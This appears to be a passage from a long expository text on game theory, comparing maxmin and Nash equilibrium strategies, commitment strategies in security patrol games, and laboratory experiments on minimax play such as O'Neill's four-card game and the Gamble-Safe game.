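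Harsanyi concluded that rational players should use their maxmin strategies in such games. In 1972, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did not know what to recommend, though maxmin seemed preferable to them. By 1985 Aumann was blunter, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". In the guard game, the defender's maxmin strategy guarantees −0.8 whatever the attacker does. The equilibrium strategy gives the same −0.8 if the attacker plays as predicted, but risks a loss of 3 otherwise.

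But two maxmin players each have a reason to do something else. If the attacker expects the defender to guard A with probability 0.8, attacking B every time raises the attacker's expected payoff from 0.75 to 2.4. If the defender expects the attacker to play its maxmin mixture, guarding A every time reduces the defender's expected loss from 0.8 to 0.25. So if both players believed a theory that recommended maxmin to each of them, each would have a reason not to follow it. Only a Nash equilibrium avoids this problem, which is a large part of the argument for using equilibrium as a prediction.

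As advice to a defender, however, the reply is weaker. The attacker who switches to B gains a great deal, but the defender still expects −0.8. Nor does the equilibrium argument favour guarding A with probability 0.25, since every defender strategy, including maxmin, is a best response to the attacker's equilibrium mixture. The real cost of maxmin lies in the better results it forgoes when the defender can predict or influence the attacker. (Subjects in laboratory experiments sometimes favour one strategy and sometimes the other.)

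### Classes of games that keep part of the equivalence

The full equivalence between maxmin and Nash equilibrium strategies also holds in some games that are not strictly competitive. It holds, for example, in unilaterally competitive games, where any change of strategy by one player alone benefits that player exactly when it hurts the other. Kats and Thisse introduced this condition in 1992. It is weaker than strict competition because it compares only strategy profiles that differ in one player's choice.

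That is enough for the equivalence if the condition also covers mixed strategies. A switch that does not help the attacker cannot hurt the defender, so equilibrium strategies are maxmin strategies. Conversely, suppose the defender replaces an equilibrium strategy with another maxmin strategy. If the attacker could now gain by switching, the defender would fall below a payoff that the strategy guarantees, which is impossible. Under a weaker version of the condition, a player's gain need only leave the other no better off. Equilibrium strategies are still maxmin strategies in that case, but a maxmin strategy need not belong to an equilibrium. Heyman and Gupta (2019) report in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* that under either version all equilibria have equal payoffs and interchangeable strategies.

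The guard game with the 1–3 attacker fails both versions. If the defender guards each channel half the time, an attacker who switches from A to B raises its own expected gain from 0.5 to 1.5 and cuts the defender's expected loss from 2 to 0.5. Korzhyk and colleagues note that such switches are normal in security problems, because an attacker may give up a sensitive, well-guarded target for an open one that matters little to the defender.

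The changed guard game does belong to another class, the strategically zero-sum games, which Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, introduced. These games have the same equilibria as some zero-sum game. The construction rests on the fact that a player's best responses do not change if one multiplies the player's payoffs by a positive number, or adds an amount that depends only on the *opponent's* action. With *A* as the defender's payoff matrix and *B* as the attacker's, the test is whether some *γ* > 0 makes

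*B* + *γA* = (a term for each row) + (a term for each column).

For a game with two actions each, the right-hand side has this form exactly when its two diagonals have the same sum. Here one diagonal sums to 0 and the other to (3 − *γ*) + (1 − 4*γ*) = 4 − 5*γ*, so *γ* = 0.8. One can then multiply the defender's payoffs by 0.8 and subtract 2.2 whenever the attacker chooses B, and add 2.2 to the attacker's payoff whenever the defender guards B. The result is a zero-sum game:

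| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **Guard B** | −3.2, 3.2 | −2.2, 2.2 |

Guarding A with probability 0.25 is both the equilibrium strategy and the maxmin strategy of this new game, where it guarantees −2.4. In the original game it is the equilibrium strategy but not the maxmin strategy. The 2.2 that the defender loses whenever the attacker picks B is the same whichever channel the defender guards. It therefore doesn't affect which channel is better to guard against a given attack, but it does affect which attack is worst for the defender, and the guarantee depends on the worst attack.

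Strategically zero-sum games thus keep the equilibrium structure of zero-sum games, including interchangeable strategies, but can lose the guarantee. Moulin and Vial characterised them as the games in which no completely mixed equilibrium can be improved upon by correlation, for example by a mediator who draws a pair of actions and privately advises each player. Heyman and Gupta give an algorithm that tests whether a game belongs to this class and, if it does, finds an equivalent zero-sum game, in time proportional to the number of cells in the matrix. A defender could then quickly solve the zero-sum game for an equilibrium strategy, but would have to check what that strategy guarantees under the original losses.

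### When caution pays both players better

In an unprofitable game, equilibrium pays no more than maxmin guarantees. Two maxmin players can also end up with strictly more than any equilibrium would pay them. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give this example:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player mixes evenly between T and B and the column player mixes evenly between L and R, for payoffs of 1.5 and 2. The row player's maxmin strategy is to play T with probability 1/3, which guarantees 2/3. The column player's is to play L, which guarantees 1. When they play these strategies against each other, both receive 7/3, well above their guarantees, because each player's caution happens to benefit the other.

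The objection about deviating applies here as well. The row player would rather choose B for 3, and the column player would rather choose R for 8/3. If the column player switches and the row player does not, the row player gets only 2/3. The result therefore supports maxmin more as a rule that both players follow, perhaps from habit, than as a reply to a calculating opponent. In another of their examples, which allows only single actions, even a calculating opponent does not hurt the cautious player. Two maxmin players receive 6 each, compared with 5 each in the only equilibrium. If one player instead makes the best response to maxmin, that player gets 7 and the maxmin player gets 8.

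Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that such games can be built from any equilibrium of any finite two-player game. Adding suitable amounts that depend only on the opponent's action, as in the construction above, produces a game with the same equilibria in which the chosen equilibrium keeps its payoffs and maxmin guarantees them. The August 2026 version of their work also shows that mutual maxmin can beat *every* equilibrium for both players, in a way that survives small changes to the payoffs, if and only if each player has at least two actions and one of them has at least three. This cannot happen in the guard game, where each player has only two. The reverse ranking, in which some equilibrium beats mutual maxmin for both players, is just as robust and needs only two actions each, so neither rule has a general advantage.

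Maxmin also avoids the coordination problem of the Battle of the Sexes. In a third example, two equilibria have payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5), and players who choose strategies from different equilibria receive nothing. If each player picks one of the two equilibrium strategies at random, both average 1.75, whereas maxmin guarantees each 2.

Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, tries to keep the caution of maxmin without its extreme pessimism. Suppose the players tacitly agree on a pair of strategies. Each values the agreement at the worst payoff they could receive if the other honours it or breaks it for a gain. An agreement satisfies Ismail's "optimin" criterion if no other agreement raises one player's value without lowering the other's. In his main example, the only equilibrium gives each player 5 and every action guarantees 0, but one pair of actions gives each player 100. Either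 player could gain 5 by breaking that agreement, which would leave the other's 100 intact. The only deviation that would hurt the other player would also lower the deviator's own payoff by 100, so it does not reduce the agreement's value, and the criterion selects the agreement.

In two-player zero-sum games the criterion agrees with maxmin and equilibrium. In the changed guard game, one agreement it accepts has the defender guarding A a quarter of the time and the attacker always attacking B. The defender values this at −0.25, since the attacker gains nothing by switching to A. A maxmin target, by contrast, covers an opponent who would switch anyway just to do damage.

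### Committing first

A defender can also reach the −0.25 without an agreement by fixing a strategy first and letting the attacker see it. When one player fixes a strategy and the other observes it and responds optimally, the outcome is called a commitment equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium.

If the defender visibly guards A just over a quarter of the time, the 1–3 attacker gains slightly more from B than from A and always attacks B. These attacks succeed about one time in four, and the defender loses 1 each time they do, for an average loss of about 0.25, compared with 0.8 in equilibrium or under maxmin. The defender's strategy is almost exactly the equilibrium strategy, so the improvement comes from the attacker, who no longer has any reason to attack A one time in five. Publishing the mixture now helps the defender, whereas in the zero-sum game it only did no harm.

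A player with the power to commit never does worse than in equilibrium, provided that an indifferent follower chooses what the leader prefers. The leader can always commit to an equilibrium strategy, and the follower's best response will then be at least as good for the leader as the one in equilibrium. Commitment can even make it worthwhile to use an action that would otherwise be a mistake, as Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate:

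| | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| ***b*** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Action *b* always gives the row player 1 less than *a*, so the only equilibrium is (*a*, *c*), where the row player receives 1. But if the row player commits to mixing *a* and *b* evenly, the column player is willing to choose *d*, and the row player receives 2.5 on average.

The three approaches also differ in what the players must know. Unlike a maxmin strategy, a commitment strategy requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only needs to observe the defender's mixed strategy. In a simultaneous game, the attacker must also know the defender's payoffs to work out the equilibrium, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

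### How sure must the defender be?

The commitment strategy has little margin for error. If the defender guards A slightly less than a quarter of the time, the 1–3 attacker switches to A and the loss jumps from about 0.25 to about 3. The defender also loses about 3 if the attacker is in fact fully opposed and so prefers whichever attack does more damage.

| Probability of guarding A | Loss against the 1–3 attacker | Loss against an opposed attacker |
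|---|---|---|
| just under 0.25 | about 3 | about 3 |
| just over 0.25 | about 0.25 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose that the attacker is opposed with probability *π* and otherwise has the 1–3 aims, and that either kind observes the defender's mixture. The commitment strategy then loses 3*π* + 0.25(1 − *π*) on average, while maxmin always loses 0.8. The two are equal when

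3*π* + 0.25(1 − *π*) = 0.8, which gives 2.75*π* = 0.55 and *π* = 0.2.

If the probability of facing an opposed attacker is below 0.2, the defender should exploit the 1–3 attacker's preference for B. Above 0.2, the maxmin strategy is better.

Compromises do not help. For any probability *p* of guarding A between 0.25 and 0.8, the opposed attacker chooses A and the 1–3 attacker chooses B, so the expected loss is

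4*π*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *π*)*p* = 4*π* + (1 − 5*π*)*p*.

When *π* is below 0.2, the expected loss rises with *p*, so the defender should guard A as little as the cliff allows. When *π* is above 0.2, the loss falls as *p* rises, so the defender should raise *p* to 0.8. At exactly 0.2, every choice in the range gives an expected loss of 0.8. The break-even value of *π* equals the attacker's equilibrium probability of attacking A because in both cases the defender faces an attack on A one time in five. It also depends on the stakes. If the loss from a hit on A were 9 instead of 4, the break-even probability would be 0.1.

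Errors about the 1–3 attacker's aims matter too. If a hit on B is really worth only twice as much to this attacker as a hit on A, the cliff is at 1/3, and a defender who guards A slightly more than a quarter of the time loses almost 3. A defender who is sure only that the ratio is at least 2 can guard A slightly more than a third of the time and lose about 0.33. The break-even probability is still 0.2, since the formula gives the same answer for every *p* in the range. The calculation also relies on the attacker seeing the mixture. Against a 1–3 attacker who cannot see it and plays the equilibrium mixture, the defender loses 0.8 whatever the strategy, so there is nothing to gain by giving up the guarantee. (Honest users, who want no harm at all, call for a different calculation.)

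The problem becomes hard to compute with more kinds of opponent and repeated play. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) considers a player who commits to a learning algorithm against an opponent whose payoffs come from a known list with known probabilities. The opponent knows the algorithm and plans all its moves to exploit it. Many standard algorithms guarantee low regret, which means that they do almost as well as the best single action in hindsight. The best algorithm with this property can be found in polynomial time. Without that restriction, the known method for maximising average payoff is efficient only when either the game or the list of opponents is small. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for maximising the payoff against the worst opponent on the list. This worst case assumes that each listed opponent pursues its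 own payoff, so the algorithm gives no guarantee against an opponent with aims that are not on the list, whereas a maxmin strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent.

### Security games

In the guard game, the commitment strategy and the equilibrium strategy coincide except for the small adjustment that breaks the tie. Korzhyk and colleagues asked how generally this holds. In their security games, a defender assigns resources such as patrols to targets, and an attacker chooses one target. Covering the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the payoffs are otherwise unrestricted.

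Their first result is that the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimise the best payoff available to the *attacker*, which they call "minimax" strategies. The proof replaces the defender with an imaginary one who loses exactly what the attacker gains, which makes the game zero-sum. The defender's equilibrium strategies stay the same in the new game, but the attacker's have to be converted. This is done by multiplying the probability of attacking each target by the ratio of how much covering that target raises the defender's payoff to how much it lowers the attacker's, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the changed guard game the ratios are 4 for A and 1/3 for B, so the attacker's equilibrium probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.75 and 0.25. These are the probabilities in the attacker's maxmin strategy, as expected in a zero-sum game.

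Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable in all these games, including those that are not strategically zero-sum. The attacker's payoff is also the same in every equilibrium, though the defender's may vary.

Minimising the attacker's best payoff is different from maximising the defender's guaranteed payoff. In one example with three targets, the attacker gains 1 from any uncovered target, and the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third. The defender has one patrol. The equilibrium strategy covers each target a third of the time and guarantees the defender 1/3. The maxmin strategy covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 and guarantees 6/11, because the defender must cover the first target more often to offset its smaller reward.

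The defender's commitment strategies are also equilibrium strategies if any resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The defender can then use a commitment strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. If the resources are also identical, each can cover any one target, and no covered target is worth exactly the attacker's equilibrium payoff, then the defender has a single strategy that is the commitment, equilibrium and minimax strategy.

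The agreement can fail when a single schedule covers several targets. In another example, one patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker is interested only in the first pair. The defender does well if the attacker chooses target 1 and badly if it chooses target 2. In equilibrium, the patrol always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who commits covers each pair half the time, which leaves target 1 open often enough to attract the attacker, and gets 9.5. If the patrol could cover target 2 alone, the defender would not need to spend half its time on targets that nobody attacks.

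When an attacker can strike several targets at once, the defender's best strategy can depend on whether the attacker sees it. Suppose an attack on one target would be a disaster for the defender even if the target were guarded. Guarding it achieves little if the attacker cannot see the defender's strategy, so the guard is more useful elsewhere, but if the attacker can see the strategy, the guard may deter the attack altogether. In one such game with two simultaneous attacks, the equilibrium strategy never covers the critical target, and the defender's expected payoff is −12.5. The commitment strategy covers it two-thirds of the time, which leads the attacker to choose other targets and raises the defender's expected payoff to −5.

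Korzhyk and colleagues tested how common these exceptions are by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With a single attack and tied schedules, the commitment strategy failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three simultaneous attacks, failures were frequent across a wide range of settings.

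### Patrol schedules

Security agencies have used commitment models to schedule patrols. When this work first appeared in 2011, Los Angeles International Airport was using a program called ARMOR to place checkpoints on the roads to its terminals and assign bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshals Service was using a similar program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. The Transportation Security Administration was testing a third, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports, and a system for planning Coast Guard patrols was under development.

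The airport fits the favourable case because each checkpoint or dog team covers one target and the resources are interchangeable. The air marshal problem falls outside it, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back and cannot cover only one leg. The random games suggest that this seldom matters against a single attack, especially since most marshals' schedules contain only two flights and there are many to choose from.

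This is evidence that agencies adopted the models and that the strategies are stable within them, but it does not establish that the patrols stopped or deterred more attacks than other schedules would have. Korzhyk and colleagues state that the games in the deployed applications are not zero-sum, so the schedules depend on estimates of what attackers want. If those estimates are wrong, a schedule may guarantee the defender much less than a maxmin schedule for the same patrols would.

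## Laboratory experiments on zero-sum games

People who play a zero-sum game unaided have to find the right mixture themselves and then make choices that an opponent cannot predict, whereas a security agency can let a computer draw its patrol schedule at random. Since at least 1960, experimenters have paid people to play such games and compared their choices with the equilibrium mixture, which researchers usually call minimax play. Choices averaged across players are often close to this mixture, but those of many individual players are not. The payoff a defender can guarantee depends on the defender's own mixture rather than the average across players.

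### What the theory predicts

Suppose two people play the original zero-sum guard game for many rounds. In equilibrium, the defender guards A in about 80 per cent of rounds, the attacker attacks A in about 20 per cent, and the defender loses 0.8 a round on average whichever channel they guard. Neither player's next choice depends on earlier rounds. Experimenters therefore test whether action frequencies and average payoffs match the equilibrium, and whether choices are independent from round to round. In most of the experiments below, every round has a winner and a loser, so the average payoff is a win rate.

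A player can pass a test of frequencies but fail a test of predictability. A defender who repeatedly guards A four times and then B once matches the equilibrium frequencies, but an attacker who spots the cycle can hit the open channel every time. The defender then loses an average of 1.6 a round instead of 0.8.

A defender's payoffs mostly reflect what the *opponent* is doing, since every defender strategy loses the same 0.8 against the attacker's equilibrium mixture. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) treat comparing win rates as unnecessary in the laboratory, because the result follows if each pair of players chooses actions at the equilibrium frequencies. The comparison is more useful outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the exact payoffs.

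The average over players can match the maxmin strategy even when no player uses it. If half of all defenders always guard A and the other half guard it with probability 0.6, the average is 0.8, the maxmin probability. But the two groups' strategies guarantee payoffs of only −1 and −1.6, respectively.

### The four-card game

O'Neill (1987) reports the best-known experiment in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*. Each player holds an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and both play a card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both play the Joker or if they play two different number cards (counting the Ace as a number). Player 2 wins if they play the same number card or if exactly one of them plays the Joker.

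If player 2 plays the Joker with probability *q* and the number cards equally often, player 1 wins with probability *q* by playing the Joker and 2(1 − *q*)/3 by playing a number card. These probabilities are equal when *q* = 0.4. A similar calculation for player 2's cards shows that player 1 should also play the Joker with probability 0.4. In the only equilibrium, both players choose the Joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2, and player 1 wins 40 per cent of rounds.

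Earlier experiments relied on the assumption that a subject's utility rose in proportion to the money won. This game avoids that assumption because it has only two outcomes, winning or losing a single prize. It is strictly competitive as long as each player prefers winning, regardless of their attitudes to risk.

Twenty-five fixed pairs of subjects played 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round received a nickel. O'Neill reported that average frequencies and win rates were "almost exactly as predicted", but that subjects differed from one another more than the theory allows. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) lists the results for all 50 subjects, from which the following averages are calculated.

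| | Predicted | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Jokers | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Lowest and highest share | | 0.16, 0.54 | 0.23, 0.72 |
| Average win rate | 0.40 for player 1, 0.60 for player 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

If all 50 subjects had drawn cards with the equilibrium probabilities, chance would have put about two of them more than ten percentage points away from 0.4 over 105 rounds, but fourteen were that far away.

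Some of these players were highly exploitable. A player 1 who plays the Joker 16 per cent of the time guarantees at most 0.16, because player 2 can always play the Joker. In one pair, player 2 chose the Joker in 72 per cent of rounds, so player 1 would have won 72 per cent of rounds by always playing it. Player 1 actually played it only a third of the time and won 42 per cent, hardly more than the value of the game.

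The game's arithmetic explains how win rates can look so good when the mixtures are so far off. Let player 1 play the Joker with probability 0.4 + *a* and player 2 with probability 0.4 + *b*, with equal weight on the number cards. Player 1 then wins with probability

0.4 + (5/3)*ab*.

The win rate depends on the two players' errors only through their product. If both players use the Joker ten percentage points too often, player 1's win rate rises by less than two points, which is worth about nine cents over the whole experiment. A win rate near 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of equilibrium play. Players also have little reason to correct a bad mixture unless the opponent sets out to exploit it.

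### The reanalysis and the reply

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed O'Neill's data and found less support for minimax than he had. Players' choices depended strongly on earlier rounds, and several players responded to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal took this to mean that the players did not believe their opponents were playing minimax, since nobody gains by studying the past moves of an opponent who chooses at random. Behaviour also did not move closer to equilibrium as the players gained experience.

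Even the averages fail a formal test. Over 2,625 rounds, chance would rarely move the average share of Jokers more than two percentage points from the predicted value, and player 1's share was off by almost four. The error is small for most purposes, but the large sample makes it easy to detect.

Walker and Wooders later tested the individual players. They compared each subject's win rate with the Joker and with the number cards, and found a significant difference for 10 of the 50, when chance would produce two or three. If each subject's two true win rates were equal, the probability of differences this large across the whole group would be roughly one in 80 trillion. *Nash at Wimbledon* applies a newer test to these data and likewise reports that laboratory subjects conform to the theory much less closely than professional tennis players.

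To test independence, Walker and Wooders counted runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice (Joker or number card). A player fails the test by having too many runs, which means switching too often, or too few. Fifteen subjects failed, where again two or three were expected to, and 13 of them switched too often. Psychologists have long found the same tendency when they ask people to write down random sequences. An opponent can exploit it, because a number card is more likely than usual right after a Joker.

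O'Neill (1991), in *Comments on Brown and Rosenthal's Reexamination*, recalled that by the mid-1960s noncooperative game theory had found so little support in the laboratory that experimenters had almost stopped testing it. Compared with that record, predicting the average share of Jokers to within four percentage points is a success. But the average is of little use to an opponent who faces the same person for 105 rounds and can profit from that person's own habits.

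Levitt and colleagues later had 24 students at the University of Arizona play the four-card game, and the averages again came within a few percentage points of the prediction. They also tested professionals. In the student and professional groups, they could reject the hypothesis that a player used the equilibrium frequencies for roughly 20 to 45 per cent of players, depending on the group and the role.

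People may deviate from minimax play partly because they mean to randomise correctly but cannot. To address this, Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, developed a way to elicit subjects' mixed strategies directly instead of inferring them from a series of single cards. Subjects' choices still did not match their minimax strategies.

### More actions and higher stakes

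In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) tested four versions of a constant-sum game, with four or six actions per player and a prize of 5 or 10 rupees a round. (The payoffs in a constant-sum game always add up to the same number, so subtracting that number from one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum.) Ten pairs played each version for 40 rounds. The subjects were economics master's students in Delhi who had not studied game theory. They earned about 150 rupees on average, which was a lot for a student when a month's room and board in a dormitory cost about 600.

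In both games, the last action never does better than a certain other action and sometimes does worse, so nobody has a good reason to use it. The six-action game splits one action of the four-action game into three, and the equilibrium is otherwise the same. These are the rounded percentages for the four-action game:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, both players | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 0 |
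| Row player, 5 rupees | 29 | 21 | 44 | 7 |
| Row player, 10 rupees | 35 | 13 | 42 | 10 |
| Column player, 5 rupees | 42 | 29 | 25 | 3 |
| Column player, 10 rupees | 34 | 32 | 29 | 5 |

In this experiment, even the average choice frequencies differ from equilibrium by enough to affect win rates. At the lower stakes, column players chose action 1 or 4 in 45.5 per cent of rounds, and the row player's action 1 wins against either. A row player who always chose action 1 would have won that often against the average column player, compared with 37.5 per cent in equilibrium. Row players actually chose action 1 less often than they would in equilibrium.

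Doubling the prize did not bring behaviour reliably closer to equilibrium, and subjects used the useless last action more often at the higher stakes, in both games and both roles. This counts against the idea that people play badly because the stakes are too low to make thinking worthwhile. The number of actions affected behaviour more than the size of the prize did. For example, row players neglected action 2 in the four-action game but not in the six-action game.

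The subjects learned mostly from their own results. Mookherjee and Sopher found that, in all but one group, players were best described as favouring the actions that had given them the highest average payoff so far. Models in which players best-respond to the opponent's past choices fitted less well. Players gradually stopped using the last action, but the frequencies of the other actions generally did not move toward equilibrium, though forty rounds may have been too few for this to happen.

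*Does Minimax Work?* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx, 2001) reports experimental support for von Neumann's theory. But *Minimax Play by Teams* (Okano, 2008) lists that experiment among those in which behaviour departs from minimax, especially for individual players. The two conclusions are compatible if the first is about the general pattern of play and the second is about the exact predictions for each person.

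### When equilibrium is close to equal probabilities

How well the theory does also depends on the game. Ninety pairs of subjects in the United States and Israel played ten games, with nine pairs playing each game for 500 rounds. Each player had two actions, and each of the four combinations gave the row player some chance of winning a few cents. The experimenters drew these chances from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100 per cent and kept the first ten games whose only equilibrium was in mixed strategies. The players knew all the chances and saw their opponent's choices.

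The data rejected the exact equilibrium prediction for all ten games and all 90 pairs, even in the last 100 rounds. The size of the error varied greatly, and subjects came closest to equilibrium in games where the equilibrium is close to choosing both actions equally often. Across games, the distance between equilibrium and equal probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the distance between equilibrium and behaviour. The same pattern appeared among another 90 pairs who knew neither the chances nor the opponent's choices.

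In the most lopsided game, the row player should choose action A 98.5 per cent of the time and the column player 20.6 per cent. During the first 100 rounds, row players chose it 80 per cent of the time and column players 63 per cent. Their distance from equilibrium, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, was 0.47. Two players tossing coins would have been at 0.57, so the subjects did only slightly better.

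People who know nothing of the equilibrium can therefore fit it well in a balanced game by spreading their choices evenly. The four-card game is fairly balanced, but its subjects did more than spread their choices evenly, since that would have produced 25 per cent Jokers rather than the observed 36 and 43.

Learning from a balanced start can also move a player away from equilibrium. Suppose both players in the guard game begin by choosing each channel half the time. The defender's best response is to guard A more often, which moves towards the equilibrium probability of 0.8, but the attacker's best response is to attack A more often, which moves away from the equilibrium probability of 0.2. Attacking B becomes the better choice only once the defender guards A more than 80 per cent of the time. If both adjust slowly, the attacker can spend many rounds moving in the wrong direction. The column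 players in the lopsided game above were also on the opposite side of one half from their equilibrium probability.

Levitt and colleagues also found choices closer to an even split than equilibrium predicts, in a two-action game in which both players should choose red two-thirds of the time. Their 22 students chose red 61 per cent of the time, and in each role more than half departed significantly from the prediction.

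### Two heads instead of one

Okano had students at the University of Tokyo play the four-card game, with colours in place of cards because earlier subjects had been drawn to the Ace. Some students played alone, while others played in teams of two that discussed each choice and faced another team. The experiment ran for 150 rounds, but the analysis covers only the first 132 because of a computer fault in one session. It includes 18 pairs of individuals and 18 pairs of teams.

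Individuals' average play was at least as close to equilibrium as teams'. Every combination of choices occurred within two percentage points of its predicted frequency in both groups, and a test came closer to rejecting the equilibrium for teams (*p* = 0.06) than for individuals (*p* = 0.38). But win rates differed between actions for individuals and not for teams. Choices depended on earlier rounds in both groups.

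The teams also did better when each player was tested separately. In *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*, Okano (2014) rejects equilibrium frequencies for 3 of the 36 teams and 8 of the 36 individuals. If every player followed the equilibrium frequencies, chance would produce about two rejections in each group. The difference between teams and individuals is not strong evidence by itself, since a gap that large would arise about one time in five between two groups that played the same way.

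Individuals who played many Jokers in the first 66 rounds usually did so in the next 66 as well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. An opponent can learn and exploit such a lasting bias. For teams the correlation was only 0.11, which is consistent with independent draws from one shared mixture. However, one team in the role of player 1 was also exploitable. It chose the Joker in 58 per cent of rounds, and its mixture guaranteed only 0.28 instead of 0.4.

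It is unclear why discussion helped. Okano suggests that two people are better than one at noticing and abandoning an unprofitable habit, since individuals in the role of player 2 tended to keep playing the Joker even while losing with it. Further experiments did not settle the question.

The teams' advantage over individuals also shrank in a larger game. *Team vs. Individual, Hypothesis Testing vs. Model Selection, and the Minimax Model* (Okano, 2017) used a game with five actions, whose equilibrium probabilities were 3/8 for one action, 1/4 for another and 1/8 for each of the other three. Twenty-eight pairs of teams and 20 pairs of individuals played 120 rounds. The teams' frequencies were reasonably close to equilibrium in the first 60 rounds but drifted away in the last 60. Over the whole experiment, the test rejected equilibrium frequencies for 18 per cent of teams in one role and 29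 per cent in the other, compared with 20 and 25 per cent of individuals.

### What a good fit leaves open

Even a perfect fit would not show why people play as they do. Maxmin and equilibrium strategies coincide in zero-sum games, so a cautious player and one who reasons about equilibrium would both choose the Joker 40 per cent of the time.

Players can also reach equilibrium frequencies without intending to. In fictitious play, each player makes the best response to the opponent's past frequencies. In the 1950s, George Brown and Julia Robinson showed that if both players in a zero-sum game do this, their frequencies converge to an equilibrium. A player who follows this rule tries to exploit the opponent in every round and does not try to randomise.

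Okano compared minimax with several models of learning. In the first half of the experiment, when the teams' frequencies were close to equilibrium, a model in which players respond to beliefs about the opponent fitted their combined choices best. In the second half, minimax fitted best, although the formal test rejected it. A test of minimax alone shows only whether the data depart detectably from it, so a model can fail such a test and still describe the data better than other models do.

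Departures from equilibrium are just as hard to interpret. Someone who plays too few Jokers may be unable to randomise, or may be exploiting an opponent who plays too many number cards. To separate these explanations, Levitt and colleagues had poker players face a computer and warned them that it would exploit any deviation from correct play. The players deviated anyway, so believing that the opponent plays badly cannot fully explain their deviations. Against another computer that chose all four cards equally often, they won 57.5 per cent of rounds, whereas the best replies would have won 62.5 per cent.

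An experimenter can distinguish caution from equilibrium reasoning only in a game where the two lead to different choices, such as the guard game with the 1–3 attacker.

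## Laboratory experiments where maxmin and Nash strategies differ

In an unprofitable game, the maxmin strategy and the equilibrium strategy differ but have the same expected payoff. Someone who expects the opponent to play the equilibrium strategy has no monetary reason to prefer either, so an observer can learn something about how that person thinks from the choice. Theorists have argued since the 1960s about which strategy to recommend. The few experimenters who have tested which one people use found that many use neither.

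Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, studied two such games with three actions per player. The Nash strategy was riskier in one game than in the other. This risk can vary while the equilibrium payoff stays the same, as it does between the 2–1 attacker and the 1–3 attacker in the guard game.

Neither Nash nor maxmin accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game. If each theory picks out a single action, random choice would match each theory's prediction 33 per cent of the time. The results support those who found Nash play implausible in these games, but not those who expected maxmin to replace it. The theories' relative success depended on how risky the Nash strategy was, and neither clearly prevailed as players gained experience.

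### The Gamble-Safe game

Jason Shachat and Todd Swarthout introduced a simpler unprofitable game in 2004. Each player chooses between a gamble with a payoff of 2 or 0 and a safe action with a certain payoff of 1.

| | Gamble | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The row player's gamble succeeds if the column player also gambles, and the column player's gamble succeeds if the row player plays safe. In the only equilibrium, both gamble half the time and have an expected payoff of 1. Playing safe is the maxmin strategy and guarantees the same payoff. A player who gambles with probability *g* guarantees only 1 − *g*, so in this game a player's exploitability equals *g*.

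Both players playing safe is not an equilibrium, because the column player would gain by gambling. The row player would then do better to gamble too, after which the column player would do better to play safe again, and then so would the row player. In *Learning in unprofitable games*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025) analysed learning and evolutionary processes in a class of unprofitable games with three actions each. Neither the pure Nash equilibrium nor the pure maxmin strategy was stable. Play sometimes moved towards the mixed equilibrium, sometimes moved away from it and sometimes circled it. This instability may be why Morgan and Sefton's subjects did not settle down.

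### People against an equilibrium computer

Two people may fail to reach an equilibrium because their learning goes in circles or because they have no wish to stay there. *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) removed the first possibility by having subjects face a computer that played its part of the equilibrium. Sixty American undergraduates played 200 rounds, half of them in the Gamble-Safe game and half in a zero-sum game. They played each other for the first 23 rounds, then the experimenters switched everyone to a computer opponent without telling them. A payoff of 1 was worth ten cents.

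The same three researchers repeated the experiment with 110 students at Xiamen University in China and reported it in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy* (2014). This time the subjects knew from the start that they faced a computer, but not how it would play. The counts below come from the two sets of individual results for the Gamble-Safe game.

| Gambling in the last 100 rounds | 2011 experiment (30 subjects) | 2014 experiment (56 subjects) |
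|---|---|---|
| Significantly less than half the time | 16 | 28 |
| Not significantly different from half | 9 | 20 |
| Significantly more than half the time | 5 | 8 |

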